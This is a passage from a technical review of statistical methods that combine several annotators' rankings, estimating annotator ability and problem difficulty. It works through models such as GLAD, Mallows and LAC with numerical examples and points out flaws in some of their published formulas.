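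Jin and colleagues used the same reading data and a new dataset in which 199 workers compared the populations of 15 countries. They measured success by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one.

| Method | Reading level | Country population |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal annotators | 0.347 | 0.752 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.374 | 0.771 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry (Jin and colleagues) | 0.376 | 0.790 |

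Fifteen countries form 105 pairs, so the lead over Crowd-BT on populations is one pair, and the lead over equal weights is two. Jin and colleagues also report each method at its best regularisation setting, which can't be chosen this way without knowing the true order. In their simulations, the choice of model mattered when annotators differed in accuracy. With 20 items and nine equally accurate annotators, all three methods scored about 0.88. With three very accurate annotators and six poor ones, equal weights scored 0.81 and both weighted methods 0.93. When a third of each group also ranked in reverse, equal weights fell to 0.49, while the weighted methods stayed at 0.93.

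### Other ways to use ability

In tests by Meir and colleagues, P-TD performed well against more complicated algorithms. In one set of tests, people ordered four pictures by the number of dots in them, and in another they ordered four sliding puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers combined the rankings from groups of ten annotators using several voting rules. With Borda count, weighting by proximity reduced the error by about 2% on one set of dot pictures and by about 26% on one set of puzzles. With Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat by majority, the reduction reached about 42% on a task about the heights of buildings. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, which Copeland's rule often produces when ten voters have equal weights. The improvement was smaller with the Kemeny rule. More elaborate methods sometimes did better than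 P-TD but were unstable, and one of them nearly tripled the error on a set of puzzles.

*Listwise Approach for Rank Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2015) introduces CrowdAgg, which combines annotator quality with measures that give more weight to the highest positions. As with the footrule distance, finding the best order reduces to matching items to positions, which an efficient algorithm solves exactly. In experiments on two datasets, CrowdAgg was more effective and faster than traditional methods.

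The EM algorithm in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) learns to predict the better item of a pair from the items' measured attributes, and estimates how often each annotator flips the true preference. Suppose the attributes give A a 60% chance of being better than B. Two annotators who flip 40% of the time choose A, and one who flips 10% of the time chooses B. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 0.375, or a 27% probability that A is better, so the one reliable annotator outweighs the other two and the attributes together. In a second version of the algorithm, the flip probability also varies with the pair, because the same annotator may be reliable on some comparisons and unreliable on others.

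## Problem difficulty: what makes a list hard to rank

The same annotator may rank one list almost perfectly and do little better than chance on the next. The *difficulty* of a problem is how much it raises the error of every annotator who ranks it. Like ability, difficulty is often a single number that combines several causes.

### Three sources of error

A list can be hard to rank because its items are nearly equal in quality. Suppose four answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" all say Canberra and differ only in wording. In Thurstone's model, an annotator with a spread of 1 orders two answers correctly about 53% of the time if their qualities differ by 0.1. It would take about 850 such annotators for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Recording a tie makes more sense, because picking the slightly worse answer does almost no harm.

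Ranking a list may also require knowledge that few annotators have. Suppose two of four answers about combining two medicines recommend a dangerous dose. Annotators without medical training disagree about which answer sounds most convincing, but a pharmacist spots the dangerous doses at once. The remedy is to ask a pharmacist rather than add a hundred laypeople, who might only settle on the most confidently worded wrong answer.

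Finally, a list may be hard to rank because the criterion is unclear. Suppose annotators are asked to rank explanations of photosynthesis "by quality" without being told whether the reader is a child or a biology student. Some will put a short explanation first and others a detailed one. Adding annotators would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Biologists would probably split too, so the instructions need to say who the reader is.

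Five annotators could split three to two in any of these cases, so a single round of rankings doesn't reveal the cause. A second round can help, and the table shows what to expect from it.

| Source of error | Same annotators rank again | Experts rank instead | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal items | many change their minds | still split | little change |
| Rare knowledge | guesses change, misconceptions stay | mostly agree | little change |
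| Unclear criterion | most repeat their choice | still split | mostly agree |

There is some evidence for each of these patterns. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI answers and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and in 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". With only 75 repeated judgments, that difference could be due to chance. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives an example of missing skill. Crowd workers described the same reply as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. No two experts contradicted each other in this way on the conversations in question.

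Experts don't always agree, however. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that AI models labelled differently from one another. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers used such disagreement to direct experts to the parts of a labelling guide that needed revision. Revising the guide can fix an unclear criterion, but it can't remove every disagreement, because annotators may have different tastes.

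### Item response theory and GLAD

Item response theory is the statistical theory behind many standardised tests. It estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from a record of who answered which question correctly. In the two-parameter model, person j answers question i correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(a_j-b_i)}}$$

Here a is ability, b is difficulty and λ is *discrimination*, which measures how sharply a question separates able people from less able ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty and discrimination are both 1, people with abilities of 0 and 2 have chances of 27% and 73%. With a discrimination of 3, their chances are 5% and 95%. The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, fixes the discrimination at 1.

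To mark answers right or wrong, a tester needs an answer key. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model without one, called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). Several people label each image with one of two categories, and GLAD infers the correct label together with their abilities and the difficulty of the image. If b is difficulty, the formula is

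$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j/b_i}}$$

A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time at a difficulty of 1 and 62% of the time at a difficulty of 4. For a labeller with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%. A labeller with an ability of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right.

GLAD divides ability by difficulty, while item response theory subtracts difficulty from ability. As difficulty grows, everyone's chance of success therefore falls toward 50% in GLAD but toward zero in the two-parameter model. GLAD is the two-parameter model with b set to zero and λ set to one over GLAD's difficulty, so in testing terms a difficult image in GLAD has low discrimination. GLAD cannot represent a question that misleads most able people, and would treat their wrong answer as correct.

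GLAD uses EM. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the expectation step gives these log odds of label 1 against label 0:

$$\frac{1}{b_i}\left(\sum_{j:\,\text{label }1} a_j-\sum_{j:\,\text{label }0} a_j\right)$$

The difficulty multiplies the whole expression, so it changes how certain the label is but not the label itself. If the abilities were known, estimating difficulty would therefore not correct any labels.

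Modelling difficulty can still help by improving the estimates of ability. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of all the images. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates ability but not difficulty, mislabelled 8.4%, and GLAD, which estimates both, mislabelled 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then make almost no errors, and its 11.2% error rate fits a ratio of 1 to 25.

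The easy images explain much of the difference, because a method that ignores difficulty gives the bad labellers credit for answers that everyone got right. Averaged over all images, the bad labellers are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, which would give a good labeller three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images alone, a good labeller should get about 18 times the weight.

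In a test on real data, 20 online workers labelled 160 photographs as showing a smile of enjoyment or a social smile, and two certified experts supplied the ground truth. GLAD got 125 photographs right and majority vote got 115. Labelling every smile as social would have got 102 right. Whitehill and colleagues did not compare GLAD with Dawid–Skene in this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty.

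### One difficulty for the whole list

GLAD's ratio carries over directly to rankings. Give annotator j a Mallows concentration of a_j/b_i on problem i. The probability of all the rankings of that problem is then

$$\prod_j \frac{e^{-(a_j/b_i)\,d(\pi_{ij},\sigma_i)}}{Z(a_j/b_i)}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{b_i}\sum_j a_j\,d(\pi_{ij},\sigma_i)\right)}{\prod_j Z(a_j/b_i)}$$

where π_ij is the annotator's ranking and σ_i is the true order. As before, the denominator doesn't depend on σ_i, and the factor 1/b_i multiplies the total for every candidate order equally. With the abilities fixed, b_i therefore cancels when one looks for the most likely order, and what remains is the weighted Kemeny rule.

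In the earlier example of five annotators, three rank ABC and two rank BCA. Each has an ability of ln 2, so at a difficulty of 1 they judge a pair correctly two times in three.

| Difficulty b | Pair judged correctly | Probability of ABC | A is best | B is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 76% | 76% | 24% |
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 57% | 42% |
| 2 | 59% | 39% | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 54% | 28% | 39% | 43% |

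ABC is the most likely order in every row, but as difficulty increases, B eventually becomes more likely than A to be the best item. Noisier annotators have the same effect. Someone who only wants the best answer may therefore still need to know how difficult the problem is.

Difficulty also determines how much a problem reveals about its annotators. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a_j to zero gives

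$$\sum_i \frac{1}{b_i}\Big(\bar d(a_j/b_i)-d(\pi_{ij},\sigma_i)\Big)=0$$

where d̄ is the average distance that the model predicts for that ability and difficulty. In practice, EM replaces the unknown d(π_ij, σ_i) with its average over the possible true orders. Suppose an annotator with an ability of ln 2 gets two of the three pairs wrong. At a difficulty of 1 the model expects 0.90 errors, so the excess is 1.10. At a difficulty of 4 it expects 1.34, and the excess of 0.66 counts only a quarter as much. The same mistake thus pulls the ability estimate down almost seven times as hard on the easier list. New ability estimates change the weights in the Kemeny rule, and through them difficulty can change the inferred orders after all.

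The cancellation depends on dividing by difficulty. If the concentration were a_j − b_i instead, difficulty would change the ratio between annotators' weights. Suppose the three annotators who wrote ABC have an ability of 1 and the two who wrote BCA have an ability of 1.4. For BCA to win, each of its annotators needs at least 1.5 times the weight of each ABC annotator. At a difficulty of 0 the ratio is 1.4, so ABC wins. At a difficulty of 0.5 the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, so BCA wins. Subtraction therefore implies that experts matter most on difficult lists. This is plausible when a list is difficult because ranking it takes rare knowledge, but less plausible when it is difficult because the items are nearly equal.

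### Does modelling difficulty improve the result?

Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, tested the idea on ratings of how relevant a web page is to a search query. In their model, a rating is the page's true relevance plus normal noise, rounded to the rating scale. The precision of the noise (one over its variance) is the annotator's expertise divided by the difficulty. Each annotator also has some probability of giving a random rating.

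The first of the two datasets came from the search company Yandex. In it, 51 annotators gave 40,340 ratings on a five-point scale, and in-house experts had rated every page. The second came from the TREC retrieval competition, where 762 annotators gave 91,783 ratings on a three-point scale, with known ratings for 3,277 pages. The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better, and the correlation with the known ratings.

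| Method | Yandex error | Yandex correlation | TREC error | TREC correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.359 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
| GLAD | 0.760 | 0.614 | 0.736 | −0.045 |
| New model, no difficulty | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.318 |
| New model, one difficulty per query | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.399 |
| New model, one difficulty per page | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.413 |

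Lakshminarayanan and Teh were surprised that modelling difficulty made no difference on the Yandex data. The cancellation could explain this. Their estimate of a page's relevance is essentially a weighted average of its ratings, and difficulty divides all the weights by the same number. It can therefore affect the estimate only indirectly, mainly through the estimates of expertise and of random rating. Yandex annotators gave about 790 ratings each, perhaps enough to estimate expertise well without correcting for difficulty. TREC annotators gave about 120 each, and modelling difficulty helped there. Even so, Dawid–Skene, which has no difficulty parameter, had a slightly higher correlation on TREC.

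GLAD's poor result on TREC suggests that it may also do poorly on rankings. Its multi-category version treats all wrong labels as equally likely, so it penalises a rating one step off as much as one at the other end of the scale. With orders of five items, it would treat a swap of two neighbours and a complete reversal as equally bad. The Mallows model avoids this by making an order less likely the further it is from the central order.

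*Blind men and the elephant* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents the Thurstonian Pairwise Preference model, which infers a ranked list from judgments of pairs, even if these are incomplete and contradictory. Wang and colleagues used pairs because they considered it inefficient to ask crowd workers for whole rankings, which also vary a lot between workers. The model includes the difficulty of each query and separates a worker's expertise in the subject from their truthfulness, which a single ability score would merge. Wang and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

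### Difficulty of individual pairs

A list can contain both easy and hard pairs. Suppose three equally able annotators judge each pair separately and produce the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If all three pairs are equally difficult, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB tie with four votes against each. If the pair A and B is twice as difficult as the others, votes on it count half. ABC and CAB then have 3.5 votes against them and BCA has 3, so BCA wins, overriding only the least reliable majority, the one for A over B.

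With separate votes like these, pair difficulty can change the most likely order only if the majorities, weighted by ability, form a cycle. Otherwise one order agrees with the majority on every pair, and no set of pair difficulties can make another order more likely. Full rankings are more complicated because Z also depends on the true order.

Models that score each item already include a form of pair difficulty. In the model of Jin and colleagues, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses as a baseline, the annotator's accuracy γ multiplies the gap between two items' scores, so a small gap makes the pair hard for everyone. This accounts for pairs that are hard because the items are nearly equal, but not for pairs that are hard because they require rare knowledge. If most annotators can't tell a dangerous dose from a safe one, the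 model can only represent their confusion as a small gap, even though the dangerous dose is far worse. Adding one difficulty number for the whole list wouldn't help, because halving every γ has exactly the same effect as halving every gap. LAC instead describes each problem's difficulty with a matrix.

### Difficulty measured with an answer key

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimate how difficult questions are from AI models' answers. Their method, earlier called RankLLM, starts from a table showing whether each of 30 models answered each of 35,550 questions correctly. The questions come from six benchmarks with known answers, so every score depends on those answer keys.

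Each model that fails a question adds to its difficulty score, in proportion to the model's competence divided by the number of questions that model failed. Each question a model solves adds to the model's competence score, in proportion to the question's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it. The algorithm repeats these two calculations until the scores stop changing. Failures by strong models add the most difficulty. On one question that 15 models failed, GPT-4o's failure alone accounted for a third of the difficulty score.

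Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked 20 people, two of whom had co-written the paper, which of two questions was harder. Over 70 pairs, EIP matched the majority's choice 90% of the time. Counting how many models failed each question matched it 62.9% of the time, and the two-parameter item response theory model matched it 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

Rankings of open-ended answers have no answer key, and using the consensus ranking instead would make a list look easy whenever most annotators share a misconception. A question that is hard to answer may have answers that are easy to rank, for instance if one is right and three are absurd. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that harder prompts tended to have higher reward-model scores for both the preferred and the rejected answer, so a prompt's difficulty is a poor predictor of the gap between its answers.

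### Difficulty in preference datasets

Most recent measures of difficulty in preference data are based on how close two answers are in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by the difference between the scores an AI model gave the two answers. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asks for the reply "OK". The preferred answer gives it and scores 10, while the other offers further help and scores 2. The measure depends on the scorer's accuracy, because an AI model that overlooks a factual error may give equal scores to two answers when an expert would clearly prefer one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the quality gap within a pair affects both how often AI judges contradict themselves and how often they disagree with people. If so, much of the inconsistency would come from nearly equal pairs,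 which matter little for the final ranking.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) mostly captured disagreements caused by unclear criteria. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found opposing preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. They examined samples by hand and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Annotators can miss errors or weigh them differently, and disagreements caused by rare knowledge would fall into this last category. The researchers had excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences, so we can learn almost nothing about nearly equal answers from these percentages.

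Other measures don't separate the causes of disagreement. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators comparing legal texts of different quality levels preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. Leaving out any one annotator moved this figure only between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single careless person explains the errors, but small quality gaps or missing expertise could. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns several people's votes on a pair into a proportion, so a three-to-one split gives the same value whatever caused it. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several annotators reported skimming very long answers about code and relying on rules of thumb, which calls for shorter tasks.

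*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to preference pairs. It claims that its reliability scores don't penalise annotators who judged many ambiguous pairs, but the update formula suggests that they do. If the inferred preference on a pair stays at 50:50, the annotator's answer counts as half right and half wrong, whichever side it favours. Ignoring ties, someone who judged ten clear pairs correctly and also judged ten ambiguous pairs would score about 75%, while someone who judged only the clear pairs would score 100%.

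## Estimating ability, difficulty and the true order together

A method that ignores difficulty can make annotators look careless when their lists were hard. Estimating difficulty first doesn't help, because a list ranked only by careless annotators also looks difficult. Since the estimates of ability, difficulty and the true orders depend on one another, LAC estimates all three together with EM. Its equations are short enough to work through by hand, which reveals several problems with them.

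### How LAC scores a ranking

Luo and colleagues give each of the R! possible orders a prior probability p, and all problems share these probabilities. Each annotator j has an R × R confusion matrix, whose entry α_ab is the probability that the annotator puts item b in the position that belongs to item a. Each problem i has a matrix of the same size, whose entry δ_ab describes how easily people confuse a with b in that problem.

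Suppose the true order is ABC and the annotator writes BAC. B stands where A belongs, A stands where B belongs, and C is correct. LAC multiplies α_AB, α_BA and α_CC, and then the three matching entries of the difficulty matrix. Finally, it divides by one plus the number of places each item has moved, which here means dividing by 2 × 2 × 1. For a candidate order k and a ranking π, the score is

$$F_{ij}(\pi\mid k)=\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\alpha^{(j)}_{k_r\pi_r}\,\delta^{(i)}_{k_r\pi_r}}{1+m_r}$$

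where k_r and π_r are the items in position r of the two orders, and m_r is the number of places that item π_r has moved. Luo and colleagues treat this score as the probability that the annotator writes π when k is the true order.

### The algorithm and its cost

The expectation step gives every order of every problem a probability q by multiplying the prior by the scores of all the rankings of that problem:

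$$q_i(k)\propto p_k\prod_{j}F_{ij}(\pi_{ij}\mid k)$$

The maximisation step has three updates. If I is the number of problems, N_j the number that annotator j ranked, and L_i the number of annotators who ranked problem i, they are

$$p_k=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i q_i(k)$$

$$\alpha^{(j)}_{ab}=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i\sum_k q_i(k)\,[\pi_{ij}\text{ has }b\text{ where }k\text{ has }a]$$

$$\delta^{(i)}_{ab}=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_j\sum_k q_i(k)\,[\pi_{ij}\text{ has }b\text{ where }k\text{ has }a]$$

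The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The new prior probability of each order is its average probability across problems. An ability entry is the share of an annotator's problems in which b stood in a's place, and a difficulty entry is the same share among the people who ranked one problem. LAC repeats the two steps until the values converge, then returns the most probable order for each problem.

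The last two updates can't be taken literally as Luo and colleagues print them. Their numerator for the ability matrix is the same for every position r, and their denominator is the sum of R copies of it, so every entry would equal 1/R. In their difficulty update, the probability of the order cancels, leaving only the share of annotators who submitted exactly the same ranking. The versions above count position by position, which fits the paper's definition of the matrices and its example of an ability matrix, whose rows sum to one.

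Most of the running time goes into the expectation step, which compares each ranking with all R! possible orders. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend LAC for short lists and a moderate number of problems. They point out that people who compare AI models usually rank only three to seven outputs at a time.

### One round by hand

Ann, Ben and Cy rank two problems with three items each. Ben skips the second.

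| | Ann | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | ABC | ABC | BAC |
| Problem 2 | ACB | – | ABC |

The published algorithm does not specify starting values. Suppose all six orders start with a prior of 1/6 and every matrix entry starts at 1/3. The matrices then contribute the same factor to every order, so only the divisors for displacement distinguish the orders. If ABC is the true order of problem 1, the divisors are 1 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 4 for Cy, and the total divisor is 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. If BAC is the true order, the total divisor is 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. An order's probability is proportional to one over its total divisor.

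| Order | Divisor, problem 1 | Probability | Divisor, problem 2 | Probability | New prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 77.8% | 4 | 44.6% | 61.2% |
| ACB | 192 | 1.6% | 4 | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| BAC | 16 | 19.5% | 48 | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| CAB | 1,296 | 0.2% | 48 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| BCA | 576 | 0.5% | 108 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CBA | 972 | 0.3% | 108 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

ABC is clearly the most probable order for problem 1, while Ann's order and Cy's are tied for problem 2. The last column is the average of the two probabilities.

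The next step is to estimate the ability matrices, whose diagonal entries show how often each annotator seems to have placed an item correctly. Ann put A first in both problems. A belongs first with a probability of 79.4% in problem 1 and 89.3% in problem 2, so Ann's diagonal entry for A is the average, 0.84. Cy put A second in problem 1, which is correct with a probability of only 19.7%, and first in problem 2, so Cy's entry for A is 0.54.

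| | A correct | B correct | C correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ben | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Cy | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

In the difficulty matrix for problem 2, A has 0.89 in its own place, and the four entries that involve only B and C are all 0.47. These values reflect that both annotators put A first but disagreed about the rest.

The second expectation step breaks the tie in problem 2. LAC now estimates that Ann is more able than Cy, so the ability matrices favour Ann's order, ACB, by 1.8 to 1. The difficulty entries and the divisors are the same for both orders and cancel. But the new prior favours Cy's order, ABC, by 61.2 to 23.1, or 2.6 to 1. Together, the matrices and the prior make ABC about 1.5 times as probable as ACB, despite Ann's higher estimated ability.

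### What the letters stand for

The order ABC has a high prior in problem 2 because it was the likely order in problem 1. The order in problem 1 is useful evidence if A, B and C are the outputs of the same three AI models in both problems, since a model that gave the best answer once may well do so again. But if the letters are arbitrary, as when several answers are sampled from one model, the order in problem 1 is no evidence about the order in problem 2.

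If somebody swaps the letters B and C in problem 2, Ann's ranking becomes ABC and Cy's becomes ACB, although neither has changed their mind. The same calculation now favours Ann's order by 4.7 to 1 because the prior gives that order more weight, so the result depends on how the letters were assigned.

The matrices have a similar problem, because an entry for confusing A with B can be compared across problems only if A and B each mean the same thing in every problem. In ParaRank, Luo and colleagues' dataset of machine-written five-sentence paragraphs, the letters could stand for the sentences' original positions. The prior would then record how often the machine's order was already right, and the matrices could record an annotator's habit of leaving sentences where they were.

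When the letters are arbitrary, the rows and columns can stand for positions instead of items, so that one entry, for example, gives the probability that an annotator fills position 1 with the item that belongs in position 2. If the prior also stays at 1/R! for every order, relabelling the items no longer changes the result. Luo and colleagues use positions when they simulate annotators. In their example with three items, the annotator fills first place with the best item 80% of the time, the second-best 15% of the time and the worst 5% of the time. Because the simulated true orders are random permutations, the item-based matrices in the paper's equations would mix errors from different positions in these data.

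### The displacement penalty

Luo and colleagues divide by displacement because annotators confuse neighbouring items more easily than distant ones. They illustrate this only with the first position, where writing B instead of the correct A is a smaller mistake than writing C. The divisor makes less sense for a whole ranking, as the table shows for the true order ABC.

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Footrule distance | LAC's divisor |
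|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC or ACB | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BCA or CAB | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| CBA | 3 | 4 | 9 |

BCA has a larger divisor than CBA, even though BCA has one of the three pairs in the right order and CBA, the complete reversal, has none. In BCA all three items move, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. In CBA the middle item stays in place, which gives 3 × 1 × 3 = 9.

With four or more items, the reversal again has a larger divisor than the rotation that moves the first item to the end. For five items, the divisors are 225 and 80. But EBCDA, which swaps the best item with the worst, has a divisor of only 25, although it gets seven pairs wrong and the rotation BCDEA gets only four wrong. Because the displacements are multiplied, several small moves can increase the divisor more than one large move. Four items that each move one place contribute a factor of 2⁴ = 16, while one item that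 moves four places contributes a factor of 5.

The divisor also doesn't depend on who wrote the ranking. With two items, an annotator who clicks at random has 0.5 in every cell of the ability matrix, so the matrix favours neither order. The divisor still multiplies the odds of whichever order they clicked by four. An annotator who gets 60% of two-item lists wrong also pulls the result towards their own answer, because 0.4² = 0.16 is larger than 0.6²/4 = 0.09. An annotator's vote counts against their answer only when they are wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Under the weighted Kemeny rule, by contrast, the random clicker has a weight of zero and the annotator who is wrong 60% of the time has a negative weight.

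### Scores that are not probabilities

The probabilities of all possible rankings must add up to one, but LAC's scores do not. For example, if two items have the true order AB and both matrices have 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, the score is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 for AB and 0.1⁴/4 = 0.000025 for BA, which add up to about 0.66. If all entries are 0.5, the scores add up to about 0.08.

This makes LAC's probabilities extremely overconfident. An annotator who orders nine out of ten two-item lists correctly should shift the odds by 9 to 1, but in LAC the shift is more than 26,000 to 1. With two items, a mistake in first place forces a mistake in second place, yet the score treats the two positions as separate evidence. It then counts both again through the difficulty matrix and multiplies the result by four for displacement. The positions in longer lists are less tightly linked, but an item in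 the wrong place always pushes at least one other item out of place. LAC's most probable order may be right, but the probability LAC gives it is a poor guide to its reliability.

The missing normalisation also affects the estimates of ability. In a proper probability model, the total over all rankings would depend on both matrices, so the estimate of each would depend on the other. If an annotator made many mistakes on a hard list, the list's difficulty would partly explain them. In LAC, the logarithm of the score splits into one sum for ability and another for difficulty, so the algorithm updates the two separately. Difficulty affects the ability estimates only through the probabilities of the orders.

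Suppose two equally skilled annotators place 95% of items correctly on easy lists and 60% on hard ones. If one receives only easy lists and the other only hard ones, then even with the true orders known, LAC puts about 0.95 on the first annotator's diagonal and 0.60 on the second's. It therefore treats a difference in difficulty as a difference in ability, which estimating difficulty was supposed to prevent. The error is small when everyone receives a similar mix of lists, which random assignment would roughly ensure for annotators who rank hundreds of them, as in ParaRank.

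### What the difficulty matrices add

A matrix for five items has 25 entries, of which 20 are free because each row sums to one. ParaRank's 600 problems therefore require 12,000 difficulty parameters. The 25 annotators require another 500, and the prior requires 119. There are 5,981 rankings from which to estimate all of these parameters, about ten per problem.

The difficulty matrices cannot identify the true orders on their own, which makes having few data per parameter a bigger problem. Once LAC assigns nearly all the probability to one order, the row for the item in first place holds the shares of annotators who put each item first, and each later row does the same for its place. If LAC had assigned that probability to a different order, the same rows would be labelled with different items, and the matrix would fit the rankings equally well.

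Suppose ten people rank two items, six as AB and four as BA. If LAC's current estimate is AB, the difficulty matrix has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, and in the next round it favours AB by (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. If the current estimate is BA, perhaps because the four are more able, the matrix has 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. LAC then treats the problem as one that makes most people swap the items, and the matrix favours BA by the same 5 to 1. The difficulty matrix reinforces the current estimate in both cases, so evidence for one order over another has to come from the annotators' matrices, the prior and the displacement penalty.

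The matrix is still useful for describing a problem, because it can show that everyone agreed on the best answer and disagreed about the middle of the list, which a single difficulty number cannot. But a table of how many people put each item in each position gives much the same information.

### A simpler alternative

The Mallows model from the previous section can also estimate ability, difficulty and the true order together, using Kendall distance and a concentration of a_j/b_i for annotator j on problem i. The expectation step uses the formula from that section, with equal prior probability for every order. The maximisation step updates the abilities as described there. It updates each problem's difficulty in the same way, with more weight on the abler annotators.

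Normalising this model takes little work, because for Kendall distance the sum over all R! rankings has a short formula:

$$Z=\prod_{m=1}^{R}\left(1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{m-1}\right),\qquad \varphi=e^{-a_j/b_i}$$

For three items and φ = ½ this gives 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 21/8, which agrees with the probabilities in the first section. The footrule distance and the squared moves have no such shortcut. With five items, a computer can add up the 120 terms, but for longer lists, *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* notes, researchers often approximate the constant by sampling.

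ParaRank would need 25 abilities and 600 difficulties, but multiplying all of them by the same number changes nothing, so it would have 624 free parameters, compared with LAC's 12,619. The letters have no influence either. On Ann, Ben and Cy's rankings, one EM round that starts everyone at φ = ½ and holds both difficulties at 1 favours Ann's order in problem 2 by about 1.3 to 1, with or without the swap of B and C.

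The simpler model cannot represent an annotator who picks the best answer well but guesses the order of the rest, or a list with one obvious winner and four answers of nearly equal quality. It also cannot account for an annotator who favours whichever answer appeared first on the screen.

The model also needs prior distributions to keep its estimates finite. The best-fitting difficulty is zero if everybody submits the same order, and it is infinite if the rankings look random. Pairwise methods have a related issue. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* adds a "virtual annotator" to the data to stabilise Crowd-BT's reliability estimates.

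Lee and colleagues' Thurstone model has one expertise value per person and treats every task separately. They suggested item response theory as a basis for richer models of expertise, and the Mallows model above would be a step in that direction.

### Joint methods before and after LAC

Luo and colleagues describe LAC as, to their knowledge, the first method to infer ability, difficulty and true orders from full rankings without ground truth. At least one earlier method estimates all three, though it is designed for annotations of any kind. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation*, model the distances between annotations instead of the annotations themselves, so the same program can combine rankings, translations or boxes drawn around objects in a photograph, as long as the user supplies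 a suitable distance measure.

Their main model, Multidimensional Annotation Scaling (MAS), represents every ranking of a problem as a point in space, with the unknown truth at the origin. It looks for an arrangement in which the distances between the points match the observed distances between the rankings. At the same time, it assumes that

$$x_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \gamma_j\,\delta_i\,I)$$

where x is the point for annotator j's ranking of problem i, γ is the annotator's error, δ is a single difficulty number for the problem and I is the identity matrix. Clusters of similar rankings end up near the origin, and so do the rankings of annotators who have been reliable elsewhere. MAS then picks the ranking closest to the origin.

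Braylan and colleagues rely little on difficulty, as their priors show. After tuning on image annotations, they set the prior scale to 0.025 for the logarithm of difficulty and 0.25 for the logarithm of annotator error. Difficulty therefore stays nearly the same across problems unless there is strong evidence that it varies. LAC has no such prior and fits 20 free parameters to each problem.

A simpler model, MADD (Model of Ability, Difficulty, and Distances), adapts GLAD to distances, so that a nearly correct ranking earns partial credit. It assumes that a ranking's distance from the truth follows the positive half of a normal curve, whose width is the product of one parameter for the annotator and one for the problem. It also assumes that at least one annotator submitted the true order. Braylan and colleagues found that MAS usually did better on real data, and suggest MADD mainly as a baseline.

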